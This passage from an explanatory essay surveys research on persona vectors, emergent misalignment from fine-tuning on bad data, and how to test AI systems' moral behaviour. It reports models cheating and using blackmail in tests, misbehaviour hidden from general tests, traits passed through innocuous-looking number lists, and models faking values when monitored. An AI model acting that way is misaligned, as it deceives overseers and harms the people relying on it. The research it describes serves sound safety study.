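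h_new = h − (h · v)v

where h is the state, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and h · v is how far the state extends along it. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4). Real states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Runjin Chen and colleagues called directions of this kind "persona vectors" in 2025. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that how far a model shifted along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait it then showed. Chen and colleagues therefore suggested using the vectors to flag suspicious data before training. Researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that predicts and controls the broad misbehaviour.

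The *Emergent Misalignment* experiment used a model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Before training the model on bad data, the researchers found a small group of directions in its internal states that were linked to bad character. After fine-tuning on the bad data, the model normally gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When the researchers removed those directions throughout the fine-tuning, the rate was zero. Adding them to the original model, which had never seen the bad data, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

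In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features in well-behaved models, and returned badly behaved models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Stories about villains were not enough to make a model behave badly, because the form of the training examples also mattered.

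Emotions also seem to have counterparts inside language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By strengthening or weakening these, they changed how the model behaved, including how often it cheated on tasks or used blackmail in tests. This doesn't show that the model feels anything. A representation of fear could help it write about a frightened person, so inferring a feeling from the representation would be another reverse inference.

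Researchers have far more access to an open model than to a brain. They can read every number in the model, while Hu and colleagues couldn't confirm that the current they applied had coordinated two brain areas as intended. A model researcher can change one direction, ask the same question thousands of times, and then restore the model exactly. She can also train a copy on different data, knowing that the data is the only difference between the two models. Brain scientists can't make that comparison because they can't raise the same participant twice.

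That makes the contrastive question much easier to answer. We can say why one copy gives malicious answers and the other doesn't, because we know what differed in their training, which directions moved, and what happens when we move them back. This account meets the four tests of a mechanistic explanation much better than any we have for the loyal trustee.

The account still has gaps. Researchers name a feature after reading examples of when it is active, and the name may be wrong or too narrow. They can also find a direction that controls behaviour without knowing how the rest of the network uses it, just as disabling a transistor could stop Donkey Kong from running without showing how the chip worked. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson argues that moral understanding forms early in a model's training, while its refusals depend on a separate,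 much narrower control that developers add later.

Developers also cannot be sure of finding every problem. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues showed that later training on good data can hide broad misbehaviour from general tests while leaving it intact for prompts that resemble the original bad data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by training on lists of numbers that a misaligned model wrote, even after researchers have removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666, leaving lists in which no reader would find anything wrong.

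### What builders can take from the human evidence

The clearest advice is to test machines by what they do. People who took part in the shock experiment kept far more money than people who only read about it said they would keep. A machine's account of what it would do deserves no more trust than the readers' accounts. Builders should give the machine tasks in which doing wrong would help it succeed, and matching tasks in which doing wrong wouldn't help, as Reblitz-Richardson did.

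Tests of a machine's moral behaviour should vary one thing at a time. If a machine acting as trustee for a child behaves worse when it is less likely to be caught, its good behaviour depended partly on supervision. If it behaves no better when misconduct would do the child more harm, it was probably not protecting her. These tests work only if the machine doesn't recognise them as tests. Reblitz-Richardson cites evidence from 2024 that models can pretend to have the values their developers want when they infer that someone is monitoring them.

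Builders should measure understanding, shared feeling and concern separately, because people can have one without the others. A chatbot that responds tenderly to a sad message has shown at most that it recognises sadness. Making a machine consider who might get hurt before it acts also makes sense, because attention sometimes helps psychopathic people and reasoning helped both models that had a gap. But reasoning moved the models towards the stated rule, so people still need to write good rules.

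Other findings about humans are harder to apply to machines. Praise from an adoptive mother seems to protect a child with an inherited risk of callousness, but there is no obvious reason to expect "good job" in a model's training data to work the same way. Damage to the prefrontal cortex harms moral development more in infancy than in adulthood, which might suggest that builders should teach morality early in training. Experiments on networks would be much better evidence for this, because networks differ from infants.

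The comparison with people is least reliable when one model does the work of many people. Suppose 1,000 families each have a fund with its own human trustee, and 1% of trustees are thieves. About ten families lose their money, and the other 990 can help catch the thieves. Now suppose one model runs all 1,000 funds and has a 1% chance of being disloyal. The expected loss is the same, but there is a 99% chance that nobody loses anything and a 1% chance that everybody does. Families manage the first kind of risk through audits, references and insurance. With the second kind, a second copy of the model would be a poor auditor because it would probably have the same fault.
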